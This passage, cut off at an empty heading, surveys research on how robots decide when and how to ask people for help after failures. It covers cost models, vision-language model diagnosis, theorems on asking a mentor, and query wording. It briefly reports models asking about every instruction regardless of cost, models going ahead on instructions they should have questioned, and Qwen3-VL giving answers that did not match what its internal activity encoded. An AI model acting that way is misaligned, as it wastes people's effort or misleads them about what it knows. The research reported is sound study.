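Pathak and Krishna believe that the models miss what matters in the images. When they described the relevant fact in a sentence, two models they tested chose the right cause 90% and 100% of the time. In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) found a different problem in a newer model, Qwen3-VL, whose answers didn't always reflect the information it had. They showed it two robot arms that had failed to open a door and asked which arm had moved too late. Its answers were almost perfect with one wording of the question and no better than chance with another. A simple classifier could read the right answer from the model's internal activity almost every time.

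Pathak and Krishna then let their six models choose between acting and asking, and told them what a question cost. With diagnoses that were right about 32% of the time, a model should have asked about dropped objects when a question cost 1 or 3, and acted when it cost 6 or 10. None of the models did this. Qwen, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked every time, whatever the cost. Llama asked 19% to 29% of the time, even when the cost was low. InternVL3 asked less often as the cost rose, but its rate fell only from 97% to 77%. When a question cost 10, Qwen's constant asking cost 4.6 to 6.3 more per failure than acting would have.

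Giving the model the threshold didn't solve this. Cosmos-Reason2 asked in as many as 89% of cases when it was told the costs. When it was told to ask if its confidence fell below the threshold, it asked in only 11%, because it was always 100% confident.

These tests used only 35 or 36 failures of each kind, so small differences between models mean little. But that is enough to show clearly when a model asks every time at every price.

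Pathak and Krishna recommend that developers, rather than the model, decide when a robot should ask for help. Before the robot goes into use, its developers would stage each kind of failure, measure how often the robot diagnoses it correctly and set a fixed rule from the results. They would have to measure again whenever the model, the surroundings or the costs changed. This is feasible for a warehouse robot that handles a known set of boxes, but much harder for a home robot that will encounter objects nobody thought to test.

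### What an answer is worth

A single answer helped the models a lot. Pathak and Krishna report that the four models with enough data chose the right repair 70% to 81% of the time when they asked. The scripted helper was right 80% of the time, so the models mostly repeated its answers.

The helper made this easy by using almost the same words as the list of causes. If the object was too heavy, it might say "that one is heavier than it looks". Pathak and Krishna then gave the same information in more everyday language, avoiding every word from the list. Qwen's success rate fell from 79% to 54%, and Cosmos3-Nano's from 77% to 48%. Cosmos-Reason2's fell by only 3 points and Llama's by 6. When told that only half of the object was visible, one model answered that the robot didn't know the object's name.

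A drop of that size can make a question not worth asking. When Cosmos3-Nano had to name a cause from the images alone, it was right about 35% of the time across the two kinds of failure. An answer in everyday words raised its success by about 13 points, but a question with a cost of 3 has to add 30 points to break even. Qwen gained about 30 points, so asking would roughly break even.

The script probably makes real conversations look simpler than they are. It always had access to the true cause, even when it gave a wrong answer, and its replies didn't depend on what the robot had asked. A real owner may not know why the mug slipped, and may answer a different question from the one the robot meant. The robot also couldn't follow up on a confusing reply.

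### Reading a sensor or trying again

Before asking a person, the robot can check whether its own sensor readings explain the failure. Pathak and Krishna summarised the force and gripper readings in ten lines of text and gave them to the models. With this text alone, four of the six models now correctly named the cause of a dropped object 46% to 54% of the time, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common cause. On the 35 test failures, that is only two to five more correct answers. Qwen improved only when it had both the text and the images, and Cosmos-Reason2 didn't improve at all.

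Reading the sensors costs 0.5 in this cost model. With both text and images, Qwen was right 51% of the time, so reading the sensors and then acting would cost about 6.4 on average. Acting on the images alone would cost 7.9. Asking a person would cost 5.5 in total if the question itself costs 3, and 8.5 if it costs 6. Qwen should therefore ask when a question costs 3 and read its sensors when a question costs 6.

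In this simulation, a robot with the specialised classifier that read force data should never ask why it dropped something. The classifier was right 99% of the time, so using it would cost about 1.6 on average. Qwen's average cost would be about 2.5 even if asking were free, because the person is sometimes wrong or unhelpful. Such a good classifier may be hard to build for a real robot, but the comparison is a reason for developers to check the sensors they already have before adding a way to ask people.

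The sensor also has to be in the right place. In the simulation by Bonin and colleagues, one arm turns a key while the other pushes the door. The key springs back when released, so the door opens only if both arms act at once and the push is strong enough. If the key arm was late, the force sensor on the pushing arm read much the same as when the push was too weak. A robot that relied on that sensor would push harder, which wouldn't help. Readings from the joints of both arms showed almost perfectly which arm had been late.

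Some causes of failure don't show up in sensor data. When the key arm was late, the push couldn't open the door, so the robot's recordings couldn't show whether the push was also too weak. A bystander couldn't have told either, but someone who uses the door every day might know that it sticks.

The robot could still recover by trying again. Bonin and colleagues had the robot correct the most likely problem first, then correct both timing and force if the door stayed shut. This fixed 297 of 386 failures within two attempts, as many as when they told the robot the true cause. When the robot stuck to a single diagnosis, it fixed 211.

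Knowing the true cause did help on the first attempt, raising the number of failures fixed from 200 to 289. This avoided a second attempt in 89 of the 386 cases, or 23%. If another attempt has a cost of 1 and does no damage, even a perfect answer is worth only about 0.23, far less than the cost of 3 that Pathak and Krishna assign to a question. Trying again is usually better for a stiff door, but a second attempt may break a glass mug.

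### Tests of stronger models

The six models that Pathak and Krishna tested have 7 to 16 billion parameters, and today's most capable models may well do better. No published study seems to have checked whether they ask less often when questions cost more, but several have tested parts of the problem.

Stronger models diagnose failures better, though still not reliably. *F4R* (2026) compared several on ViFailback, a public collection of robot failures. The best, GPT-5.6-Terra, named the right cause 65% of the time. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on recordings of failures. On recordings that averaged 12 seconds, it identified the type of failure 50% of the time from video alone and 60% when it also had the robot's motion and gripper readings. On recordings that averaged 54 seconds, it scored 39% with or without the readings. When Dong and colleagues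 used the readings to pick out key moments and described the motion in sentences, accuracy rose to 73% on the short recordings and 58% on the long ones.

Using Pathak and Krishna's figures, 50% is below the threshold for asking and 60% is just above it, so the extra readings could be enough to change the decision. But the failures and lists of causes differ between these tests, so developers would still need to measure accuracy on their own robot.

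Stronger models also tend to go ahead when they should stop and ask. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six models 6,069 instructions that a robot shouldn't carry out as given, each with a photograph of the scene. Some referred to an object that wasn't there, and others could have referred to any of several objects. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, but it held back or asked for clarification in only 39% of cases. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google designed for robots, did so in 16.5%. When an instruction could have referred to several objects, such as "get my mug" when there are two mugs, the six models held back only 2.6% of the time on average. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made it hold back less often.

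On 1,000 of the instructions, telling the models that they were allowed to hold back raised the rate at which they did so from 18% to 91% for Gemini Robotics-ER and from 15% to 88% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But the robot should not have carried out any of the instructions in the test, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the models can distinguish necessary questions from unnecessary ones, and people would soon stop answering a robot that asked about every instruction.

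### When the harm can't be undone

Pathak and Krishna's model leaves out irreversible harm, because it assumes that the robot can always undo a wrong repair and start over. If the robot has already smashed the user's only glass mug, for example, asking why the mug slipped won't bring it back. Raising the penalty for mistakes doesn't fix the model, because the robot must still attempt some repair, even when the safest choice is to leave things alone.

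The robot therefore has to ask before it does something irreversible. It can't learn which actions are dangerous by trying them all, the way many learning algorithms do. But if it asked about everything, it would be of little use. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) investigates whether a machine can stay safe while asking less and less often.

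They consider an agent, such as a robot, that makes T decisions in a row. At each step t, it sees a situation x_t and either acts or asks a mentor what they would do. Every action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe (any harm that can't be repaired) at that step. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps safely is the product of these probabilities, so even an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

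The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own:

regret = μ(x_1, m_1) × … × μ(x_T, m_T) − μ(x_1, a_1) × … × μ(x_T, a_T)

Here m_t is what the mentor would do at step t and a_t is what the agent does. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

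### What the theorem assumes

The mentor must follow a fixed policy, m = π(x), and answer before the agent acts. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the theorem guarantees only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor.

Advice about one situation must also be nearly as safe in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. For any two situations x and x′, it requires

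|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

The left side is the difference in safety, in situation x, between the mentor's action for x and the mentor's action for x′. L is fixed, so the closer the two situations are, the less safety the agent can lose by reusing advice from x′ in x.

Finally, the agent must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and that set can't be too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension. When there are two possible actions, this is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy for every combination of actions. For example, each policy might grip an object gently if it weighs less than w and firmly otherwise, with a different w for each policy. For any one object, some policies grip gently and others grip firmly. But no policy grips a heavier object gently and a lighter one firmly, so the VC dimension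 is 1.

The theorem requires the set of policies to have a finite VC dimension and the situations to be partly random, so that they can't all be chosen to be as difficult as possible. It also holds without the randomness if the set of policies has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

Plaut and colleagues prove that without this restriction on the policies, any agent whose rate of asking questions shrinks to zero will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. They prove this by dividing the possible situations into many small groups. Each group has its own safe action, and learning about one reveals nothing about the others. There are more groups than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough steps the risks add up to near certainty.

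### How often the agent asks

When the assumptions hold, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves both goals. The agent keeps a collection of possible policies and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step it picks a policy, and it asks for help if the mentor has never chosen the recommended action in a similar enough situation. It also occasionally asks at random so that it keeps learning. The weighting limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

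The upper limit on the number of questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. The limit on the share of steps with a question therefore falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)), which is very slow unless n is small. With one measurement, halving this limit takes 64 times as many steps. With ten measurements, it takes about 4.4 trillion times as many. These figures ignore constants and a logarithmic factor, and an actual agent might need far fewer questions than the limit allows. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a robot with a camera will stop asking within its working life.

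In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents whose actions affect the situations they face later, and who must do their task well as well as avoid catastrophe. They also improve the limit on questions. With ten measurements, halving the share now takes about 4 million times as many steps. They still describe their limits as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

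### What a real robot would need

A robot that relied on this theorem would have to recognise every unfamiliar situation, which the 2025 paper compares to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody knows how to build one. The robot's measure of similarity also has to reflect danger. A glass mug and a ceramic mug may look almost the same to a camera, but a grip that is safe for ceramic could crush thin glass. If the robot treats the two as similar, it will apply the mentor's advice about the ceramic mug to the glass one without asking.

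A robot also can't see some dangers, such as a slippery surface, until it touches the object. It could reduce this problem by touching the object or lifting it slightly before a full lift, as long as that first contact is safe.

The robot would need a reliable mentor too. People get tired, and their answers change. A mentor who raises a safety limit just to stop the questions, as two of Fong's volunteers did, no longer follows a fixed policy and may not be safe to copy. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid a use if no such mentor exists. The mentor also has to answer in time. A robot arm can often wait above a table, but a moving car may have no safe way to wait.

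It is also unclear what set of policies a home robot should start with. The set has to include the mentor's way of handling every situation, and the number of questions the theorem allows grows with the set's VC dimension. A simple rule about weight is easy to learn but leaves out most of what a careful person does in a kitchen. A set broad enough to cover all of that could require far more questions, and the algorithm would have to track an enormous number of policies.

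The theorem assumes an agent that starts with no knowledge, but a real robot has usually trained on many human demonstrations before it reaches a customer. Plaut and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that starting with such data could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the mentor would no longer have to cover every kind of situation from scratch. They leave the proof to future work.

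## How to word and form a request

Unlike Pathak and Krishna's scripted helper, real people help better or worse, and faster or slower, depending on what the robot asks for and how it words the request.

### Five forms of query

After dropping the glass mug, a robot could ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Was the mug wet?" This demands little of the person, who only has to understand the question and say one word. But the robot doesn't learn much either. If p is the chance of a yes, the average information in the answer, in bits, is

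H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The answer to a yes-or-no question gives the robot an average of 1 bit of information when both answers are equally likely, but only 0.29 bits when the robot is already 95% sure that the answer is yes. It may still be worth asking if a no would stop the robot from breaking a mug. Yes-or-no questions also work poorly when the true answer is "it depends". An owner who says yes to "Can I carry your mug by the handle?" may mean only when it's empty.

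A choice among options, such as "Was the mug wet, too heavy or held too loosely?", can give the robot more information than a yes-or-no question. With four equally likely options, the answer carries 2 bits. The person has to compare the options, and remember them if the robot reads them aloud. Sometimes two options are true. If none is true, the person may pick the closest one, unless the robot also offers "none of these", as KnowNo does.

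An open question, such as "Why did the mug slip?", can reveal a cause the robot would never have listed, such as a cracked handle. But the person has to work out what the robot needs to know and put it into words, and the robot has to understand the reply. Some of the models Pathak and Krishna tested lost much of the benefit of an answer when it was in everyday words.

If the robot asks, "Can you show me how to pick up this mug?", the owner can show things that are hard to describe, such as the angle of the gripper. A demonstration takes longer than a description, and the owner has to be able to steer the arm. A single demonstration also doesn't show which of its details matter. If the owner approaches the mug from the left, the robot may learn to approach every mug from the left.

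A request for a physical action, such as "Please put the mug back in my gripper", needs someone nearby who can do it. The help can rescue the current attempt, but the robot learns almost nothing about why it dropped the mug and may drop it again. The person may also pick up the wrong mug.

Robots can combine these forms. In *Human-Robot Collaboration and Dialogue for Fault Recovery on Hierarchical Tasks*, Blankenburg, Zagainova and colleagues programmed a furniture-assembly robot to hold a short conversation after a failure. If it drops a part, it says so and asks whether it should try again. If the person says yes, it asks them to put the part back where it was. If they say no, it asks whether they will place the part themselves, and if they refuse that too, it says it will try again later. The robot only has to recognise "yes" and "no", which makes the conversation reliable. But the person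 can't call off the task, and someone who says no twice about a glass mug may well want the robot to leave it alone.

### Which questions people find easy

Yes-or-no questions can ask for different kinds of information. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) distinguishes label questions, which ask whether an attempt was correct, from feature questions, which ask about one aspect of the task, such as "Does it matter that this mug is glass?" or "Does the mug have to be upright?" Cakmak and Thomaz were interested in good questions partly because, in earlier work, people teaching a robot sometimes ignored questions they thought were bad.

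The first study examined what people ask when they are the learners. Twelve participants watched two recordings of each of four simple tabletop tasks, which stood in for jobs such as making a sandwich or sorting laundry. Before trying each task, they had to ask an experimenter at least three questions about it. They averaged about 41 questions each across the four tasks. Of these, 82% were feature questions, 14% were label questions and 4% were requests for a demonstration. Participants could replay the recordings whenever they liked, which probably reduced the need for further demonstrations.

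Although the experimenter had told participants that they could ask anything, 81% of their questions were yes-or-no questions. They also gestured or used the objects on the table in 62% of questions. For example, one participant gripped a block in several ways while asking whether the grip mattered. A robot could similarly hold its gripper near the top of a mug, then near the bottom, and ask whether the height matters, without having to explain where the "top" of a grasp is.

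In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour soda. They guided its arm through each task twice, and Simon then asked two scripted questions. The table gives average times and how many participants ranked each type of question best.

| | Label question | Demonstration request | Feature question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | "Can I pour at different heights?" |
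| Time to ask | 14.1 s | 7.4 s | 9.6 s |
| Time to answer | 3.3 s | 24.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Ranked easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Ranked smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |

Label questions were quick to answer but slow to ask, because Simon had to perform the whole movement first. Label and feature questions each took about 17 seconds, including the time to ask, and demonstration requests took about 31. Feature questions would have been faster if the experimenter hadn't needed to repeat them for several participants, all non-native speakers of English. The differences in ease could be due to chance, but the preference for feature questions as the smartest is unlikely to be. Simon always asked label questions about cereal, demonstration requests about salt and feature questions about soda, so the tasks may have affected the results.

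Almost everyone answered the label and feature questions with a bare yes or no, which left out some information. One participant wrote afterwards, "I said yes, but that would only work for a full box of cereal". Some participants kept their answers short because they didn't expect Simon to understand anything longer. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that robots should at least be able to interpret "sometimes" and "possibly".

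A no to a label question is also hard to use. If the robot carries the mug across the room and asks, "Was that right?", a no could refer to the grip, the speed or the choice of mug. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend asking after each part of the movement instead, which narrows down the mistake but takes more questions. The robot still has to perform the movement, which could break a mug or, as they note, spill cereal. It can ask a feature question before it moves.

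They recommend that robots mainly ask feature questions, though these are the hardest for a robot to generate in a form people can understand. Simon's questions were written in advance. The participants were also there to teach Simon and were watching it, whereas a person at home may be busy with something else when the robot asks for help.

### "Help me" or "Hand me the white leg"

A helper who hasn't been watching the robot needs to be told exactly what to do. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (2014), Stefanie Tellex, Ross Knepper and colleagues describe a team of small robots that assemble IKEA tables and ask a nearby person for help when a step fails. The group later published a journal version, *Recovering from failure by asking for help* (Tellex, Li and colleagues, 2015).

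The robots follow a 48-step plan. Each step has conditions that must be true before it starts and others that must be true when it ends. For example, after a robot picks up a table leg, the leg should be in its gripper. A motion-capture system tracks every robot, person and part, and the software checks the conditions against its readings. If a condition is false, the software pauses the assembly and searches a list of possible human actions for one that would make the condition true, such as handing the robot a particular leg. It then has to turn this action into a sentence.

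Many robots can turn spoken commands into actions. Tellex and colleagues reversed this process, going from an action to a sentence, and called it inverse semantics. They started with a model called G3 (Generalized Grounding Graph), which links each phrase to its grounding, the thing or action it refers to. For example, "the white leg" should link to a white leg, and a whole sentence should link to an action.

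For each phrase, G3 estimates the probability that the phrase fits a proposed grounding. It multiplies these probabilities to get a score for the whole sentence:

f(Λ, Γ) = p(φ₁ | λ₁, Γ₁, M) × p(φ₂ | λ₂, Γ₂, M) × …

Here Λ is the sentence, its phrases are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and Γ is one complete set of groundings. Γ₁ contains the groundings relevant to the first phrase, φ₁ means that the phrase fits them, and M is the robot's model of the scene. To train G3, the researchers collected 326 requests from online workers, who watched videos of people assembling furniture and wrote what they would say to get someone to do the same.

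The simplest way to use this score, which Tellex and colleagues call S1, is to pick the sentence that best fits the desired action. S1 favours short sentences, because every extra phrase multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1. "Give me the white leg" therefore always scores at least as well as "Give me the white leg that is on the black table", even when there are several white legs.

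Their full method, S2, also considers what else the listener could take the sentence to mean. It gives each sentence the score

S2(Λ) = (sum of f(Λ, Γ) over groundings with the desired action) / (sum of f(Λ, Γ) over all groundings)

This is the model's estimate of the chance that the listener will do the right thing. The formula assumes that every set of groundings is equally likely before the robot speaks.

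Suppose the robot needs the white leg on the black table, and another white leg is on the floor. "Give me the white leg" fits each leg with a score of 0.9. Adding "that is on the black table" multiplies the score by 0.9 for the leg on the table and by 0.1 for the leg on the floor, which gives 0.81 and 0.09.

| Request | S1 score | S2 score |
|---|---|---|
| "Give me the white leg" | 0.9 | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5 |
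| "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 0.81 | 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09) = 0.9 |

The short sentence scores best on S1, and the long one scores best on S2. If there were only one white leg, the longer sentence would have no advantage on S2. Calculating S2 is slow because the software must consider every possible interpretation, so it calculates S2 only for the sentences that scored best on S1.

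### Testing the requests on people

Tellex and colleagues first tested the requests online. Workers saw a request and a picture of the scene, then chose which of five videos showed the action the robot wanted. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| How the request was produced | Example | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | "Help me." | 21.0% |
| Template | "Please hand me part 2." | 47.0% |
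| S1 | "Give me the white leg." | 52.3% |
| S2 | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table." | 64.3% |
| Written by the researchers | "Take the table leg that is on the table…" | 94.0% |

People given only the request "Help me" did no better than guessing. S2 beat the other automatic methods, but people still misunderstood more than a third of its requests, compared with 6% of those the researchers wrote and refined by hand. Many workers confused "near the black table" with "under the black table". Tellex and colleagues suggest adding more prepositions, such as "next to", so the software can be more specific.

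Sixteen people then worked alongside the real robots for 15 minutes each. They sat behind a whiteboard with their own furniture kit to assemble, and helped only when a robot asked. The robots always said "Please help me" to eight of them and used S2 with the other eight. The robots waited up to 60 seconds for help before moving on to another part of the task.

| | "Please help me" | S2 |
|---|---|---|
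| Help given without errors | 57.1% | 77.6% |
| Help completed within 60 seconds | 70.3% | 80.0% |
| Average time to help, excluding handovers | 33.3 s | 25.1 s |

Only the improvement in error-free help was statistically significant. People who heard "Please help me" could often succeed eventually by trying one action after another, so their overall success rate wasn't much lower. They also complained that they didn't know what the robots needed, while the S2 group rated the robots much better at communicating their needs.

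The study shows that a specific request works better than a vague one. It doesn't show that the listener model is needed, because none of the 16 people heard requests from templates or S1. A template that named parts by colour and position might do as well as the listener model in a scene with few objects. Experimenters also had to step in 39 times, about once every six minutes, to protect the hardware, stop infinite loops or restart software.

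Some participants answered a request with a question, which the robots couldn't understand. Others understood the request but struggled to carry it out. About half of all requests were for a handover, and people found handovers difficult even after practising. Tellex and colleagues suggest that a robot could instead ask the person to put the part on the ground nearby. A robot can therefore improve a request by changing the action it asks for as well as the wording.

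*Temporal Spatial Inverse Semantics for Robots Communicating with Humans* extends the method to sentences about where things used to be. A robot with two identical glass mugs in front of it could then ask for "the mug that was on the coffee table". The request only works if the listener remembers where the mug was.

A current language model could write far more natural requests than Tellex and colleagues' small grammar, but a fluent request can still be ambiguous if it could refer to either of two mugs. The model could write several requests, a second model could interpret each one in the scene, and the robot could use the request that the second model most often interprets correctly. The second model might be a poor substitute for a person, though, because a wording change that misleads a model, as in Bonin and colleagues' test of Qwen3-VL, may not mislead people. The person must also be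 able to see what the request refers to, which made a large difference in Ekpo and colleagues' browser game.

### Context and the robot's own guess

When a robot asks for a fact, the person may not know what the robot can see or why it is asking. Stephanie Rosenthal, Anind Dey and Manuela Veloso began testing in 2009 how extra information in a question affects how accurately people answer. The blog post *Ask The Right Question* (2012) summarises two of their later experiments. In one, people built things from blocks while a toy robot asked them about the blocks' shapes. In the other, a mobile robot led people through a building and asked for help finding a room. Hidden operators controlled both robots. Participants had limited time for their tasks and could ignore the questions.

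The researchers varied four kinds of information in the robot's questions. The robot could describe its surroundings, give its own guess, say how unsure it was or explain which sensor data it had used. A robot that dropped a mug could include the first three by asking, "I just dropped a glass mug by the sink. I think it was wet, but I'm not sure. Was it?"

The robots had to give context with their questions to get correct answers, and people answered more carefully when the robots expressed uncertainty. The participants didn't seem to notice this uncertainty, so a developer who only asked people which wording they preferred could miss its effect. Specialists in human-robot interaction predicted which combination of information would work best, but in both experiments a different combination produced more accurate answers. Developers therefore have good reason to test a robot's questions on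 ordinary people, even if the wording seems clear.

### When the question suggests the answer

A robot that gives its own guess shows what sort of answer it needs, but may lead the person to agree. The wording can add to this pressure. In Cakmak and Thomaz's study of human learners, people who ended a question with "right?" strongly expected a yes. One learner had already started moving with the other hand before asking whether either hand would do.

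A yes is much weaker evidence if people tend to agree with whatever the robot suggests. Suppose a robot's guesses about why it dropped something are right 40% of the time, and it asks, "The mug was wet, right?" If the owner answers correctly 90% of the time, a yes raises the chance that the guess is right from 40% to 86%. But if politeness or haste turns half of the owner's noes into yeses, a yes raises it only to 54%. The robot can't tell from the yes alone which kind of owner it has.

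There is some evidence that people resist suggestions from robots. *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* (2013) reports an experiment in which Cindy Bethel and her team at Mississippi State University showed 100 people a slide show of a man stealing money and a calculator. Either a person or a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden human then questioned them about it. Some questions mentioned objects that hadn't been in the slides. When a person asked these questions, the witnesses' recall was 40% less accurate than that of people who had heard no false details. When the robot asked them, the false details had no effect, according to Mississippi State University's copy of the report.

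This result may not apply to a robot that asks about its own failures. The witnesses had seen the theft themselves, but an owner who was in another room when the mug fell has no memory to check the robot's guess against. The owner may also assume the robot knows more about its gripper than they do. The experiment had only about 25 people in each of its four groups, so it could have missed a small effect.

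Children may be especially likely to agree. *Three and 4 year old childrens response tendencies to various interviewers* (2016) reviews evidence that three- and four-year-olds tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions. Three-year-olds answer such questions faster than six-year-olds, which suggests they say yes on impulse. Older preschoolers have more self-control, but social pressure may still affect their answers. A home robot should not treat a small child's yes as permission to pick up the glass mug.

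With adults, a robot could reduce the risk by asking, "Was the mug wet or dry?" instead of "The mug was wet, right?" Before giving its own guess, it could also ask what the person saw. Someone who didn't see the mug fall would have little to report, but the robot can include evidence with the question, as Fong's robot did with its picture of the cardboard cat.

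## Showing users what went wrong

Someone has to work out that the glass mug's material caused the crash before the mug's owner can say whether the material should matter. People are bad at this without help, because a detail that nobody would think to mention can make a learned policy fail.

Owners may also struggle to list everything that matters for a task. Peng and colleagues ran a pilot study in VIMA, a simulator in which a robot arm moves objects around a tabletop. They asked five people which features of the objects were relevant to a series of tasks, and none did better than chance. Two people included irrelevant features. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", they listed the colours of both objects because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three left out features that mattered. When the task was to put an object on the blue pan, they chose only the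 colour because it didn't occur to them that the goal could be anything other than a pan.

Five people are a very small sample, but it is easy to imagine others making the same mistakes. These mistakes suggest that a robot should ask about one feature at a time, which means it first has to work out which one.

### Searching for the cause

Peng and colleagues' method, Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation (DFA), finds this feature by comparing the robot's movements with the user's. After the user reports a failure and demonstrates the task once, the software varies the scene to look for a version in which the policy would have moved as the user did. A replay of the robot succeeding in the altered scene is called a counterfactual demonstration.

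Many changes might make the policy succeed, so the software looks for the smallest:

minimise over Δφ: Σ_{i,j} 1[Φ(s′)_{ij} ≠ Φ(s_cf)_{ij}]

such that |a_t^cf − a_t^h| < ε at every step t

Here s′ is the scene in which the robot failed, Δφ is a change to it, and s_cf is the scene after the change. Φ turns a scene into a list of features, so Φ(s′)_{ij} is feature j of object i, such as the material of the mug. The first line counts the features that differ between the two scenes. In the second line, a_t^cf is what the policy does at step t in the altered scene and a_t^h is what the user did. The two must differ by less than a small limit, ε, throughout the task.

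Suppose the robot describes the kitchen by the mug's material, the mug's colour and whether there is a coffee table. The search might give these results:

| Change to the scene | Features changed | Does the policy now move as the user did? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the coffee table | 1 | No |
| Make the mug red | 1 | No |
| Make the mug ceramic | 1 | Yes |
| Make the mug ceramic and red | 2 | Yes |

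The software would choose the ceramic mug. Removing the table would prevent the crash, but the robot still wouldn't reach for the mug properly, so that change fails the test.

Sometimes several changes of the same size work, so the user sees the failed attempt next to the successful replay and checks whether the proposed cause makes sense. If no change works, the cause isn't on the list of features. For instance, the mug might have been in an unfamiliar place. In that case, the robot has only the user's one demonstration to learn from.

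### Turning one answer into many demonstrations

If the user says that the feature is irrelevant to the task, DFA copies the demonstration once for every other version of the feature it knows about, changes the feature in each copy, and trains the policy on the copies. VIMA has 81 colours, so a user who says that colour is irrelevant can turn one demonstration into 81. In MIT EECS's *A faster way to teach a robot*, Andi Peng explains the appeal: "I don't want to have to demonstrate with 30,000 mugs."

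The copies change how the scene looks but keep the user's movements exactly the same, which can cause errors if the software misinterprets the user's answer. An owner who says that the material doesn't matter probably means that they want the mug whatever it is made of. The software instead treats the same movements as suitable for every material, even though thin glass needs a gentler grip. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because the simulated arm in VIMA only chose where to pick up and put down objects. A kitchen robot would still need another way to choose its grip, such as a force sensor.

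### How well people used the replays

In the main study at MIT, 20 people each saw 12 tasks, which gave 240 responses. The tasks came from VIMA and two simpler simulations. In one of the simpler simulations, an agent moved to a coloured goal. In the other, it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach the goal. The researchers made the agents fail by changing an object's colour or shape, adding a distracting object or changing something that wasn't on the list of features, such as the location of the goal.

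Participants first watched the failure and said what they thought caused it. They then saw a counterfactual demonstration and answered again. When the cause was a changed object, they had to name both the right object and the right feature. They were significantly more accurate after seeing the counterfactual in all three simulations (p < .001), and the improvement was largest in VIMA, which has the most features to choose from.

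Peng and colleagues describe the study as between-subject, which would mean that different people saw the two conditions. But in their procedure, each person answers before and after seeing the counterfactual, so part of the improvement could come from a second look. A group that answered twice without a counterfactual would have shown how large that part was. The statistical test also treats all the answers as independent, although each person gave many of them. Still, one would expect some improvement, since the replay differs from the failure in exactly the feature that participants had to name.

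The researchers also tested whether people would reject a change that conflicted with their goal. In some tasks, they gave participants a goal for which the feature mattered, such as going to the blue object, and showed them a counterfactual in which the robot succeeded with a red one. In 79% of these cases, participants correctly said that the change didn't fit the goal.

The other 21% would be a serious problem in practice, because DFA multiplies the user's mistakes along with their demonstrations. If a user wrongly says that colour is irrelevant, the software could create 80 demonstrations that teach the robot to ignore it. The software could reduce this risk by showing the user a few of the new demonstrations before training on them. A user who sees the robot bring a ceramic mug in one of them may realise that they only wanted the glass one.

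Owners might do better or worse than 79%. The participants could compare each replay with a written goal, which an owner wouldn't have. But owners know what they want, while the participants had to keep track of goals someone else chose.

Peng and colleagues then tested whether better answers lead to better policies. They compared training on randomly chosen features, on features people had named before and after seeing the counterfactual, and on the correct feature every time. More accurate answers led to more efficient training. The participants didn't retrain the agents themselves. Instead, the researchers calculated how often people had been right in each simulation, varied the correct feature that often and varied random features the rest of the time. This shows how a given level of accuracy affects training, but it doesn't test the whole process with a real user.

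### What DFA would need in a real kitchen

DFA needs someone to list in advance the features that could change. If the robot failed because of glare from a window and lighting isn't on the list, the search may find nothing, or it may find a listed change that happens to help. For example, a red mug might stand out better against the glare, and the owner would then see a convincing replay that makes the mug's colour look like the cause.

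It also needs an image editor that can change one feature without altering anything else. Image editing has improved a lot since 2023, so this is probably less of an obstacle than it was. But the policy needs new images as the arm moves, so the software has to predict what the camera would see throughout an attempt that never happened. This is straightforward in a simulator, where the software can rerun the attempt with a different mug, but in a real kitchen it would need an accurate simulation of the room.

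Another weak point is that the study's demonstrations came from an oracle, a program that always did the task correctly, whereas in real use they would come from the owner. A person steering a robot arm may pause or take a longer route to the mug. The policy could then pick up a ceramic mug without matching the person's movements at each step, and the search would reject the true cause. A larger ε would allow for these differences but could also lead the search to accept false causes. Peng and colleagues mention measures that compare whole movements instead of single steps, which might handle pauses better.

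Finally, the search can take a long time. VIMA has 29 shapes and 81 colours, so a single object can have 2,349 appearances and a pair can have about 5.5 million. The software tries the options one by one, using privileged information about the order of the objects, and the researchers acknowledge that this may not be practical. They shorten the search by checking whether an object's presence affects the policy before trying different versions of it. They have tested DFA only in simulation, but MIT EECS reports that they hope to try it on real robots.

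### Naming the problem in words

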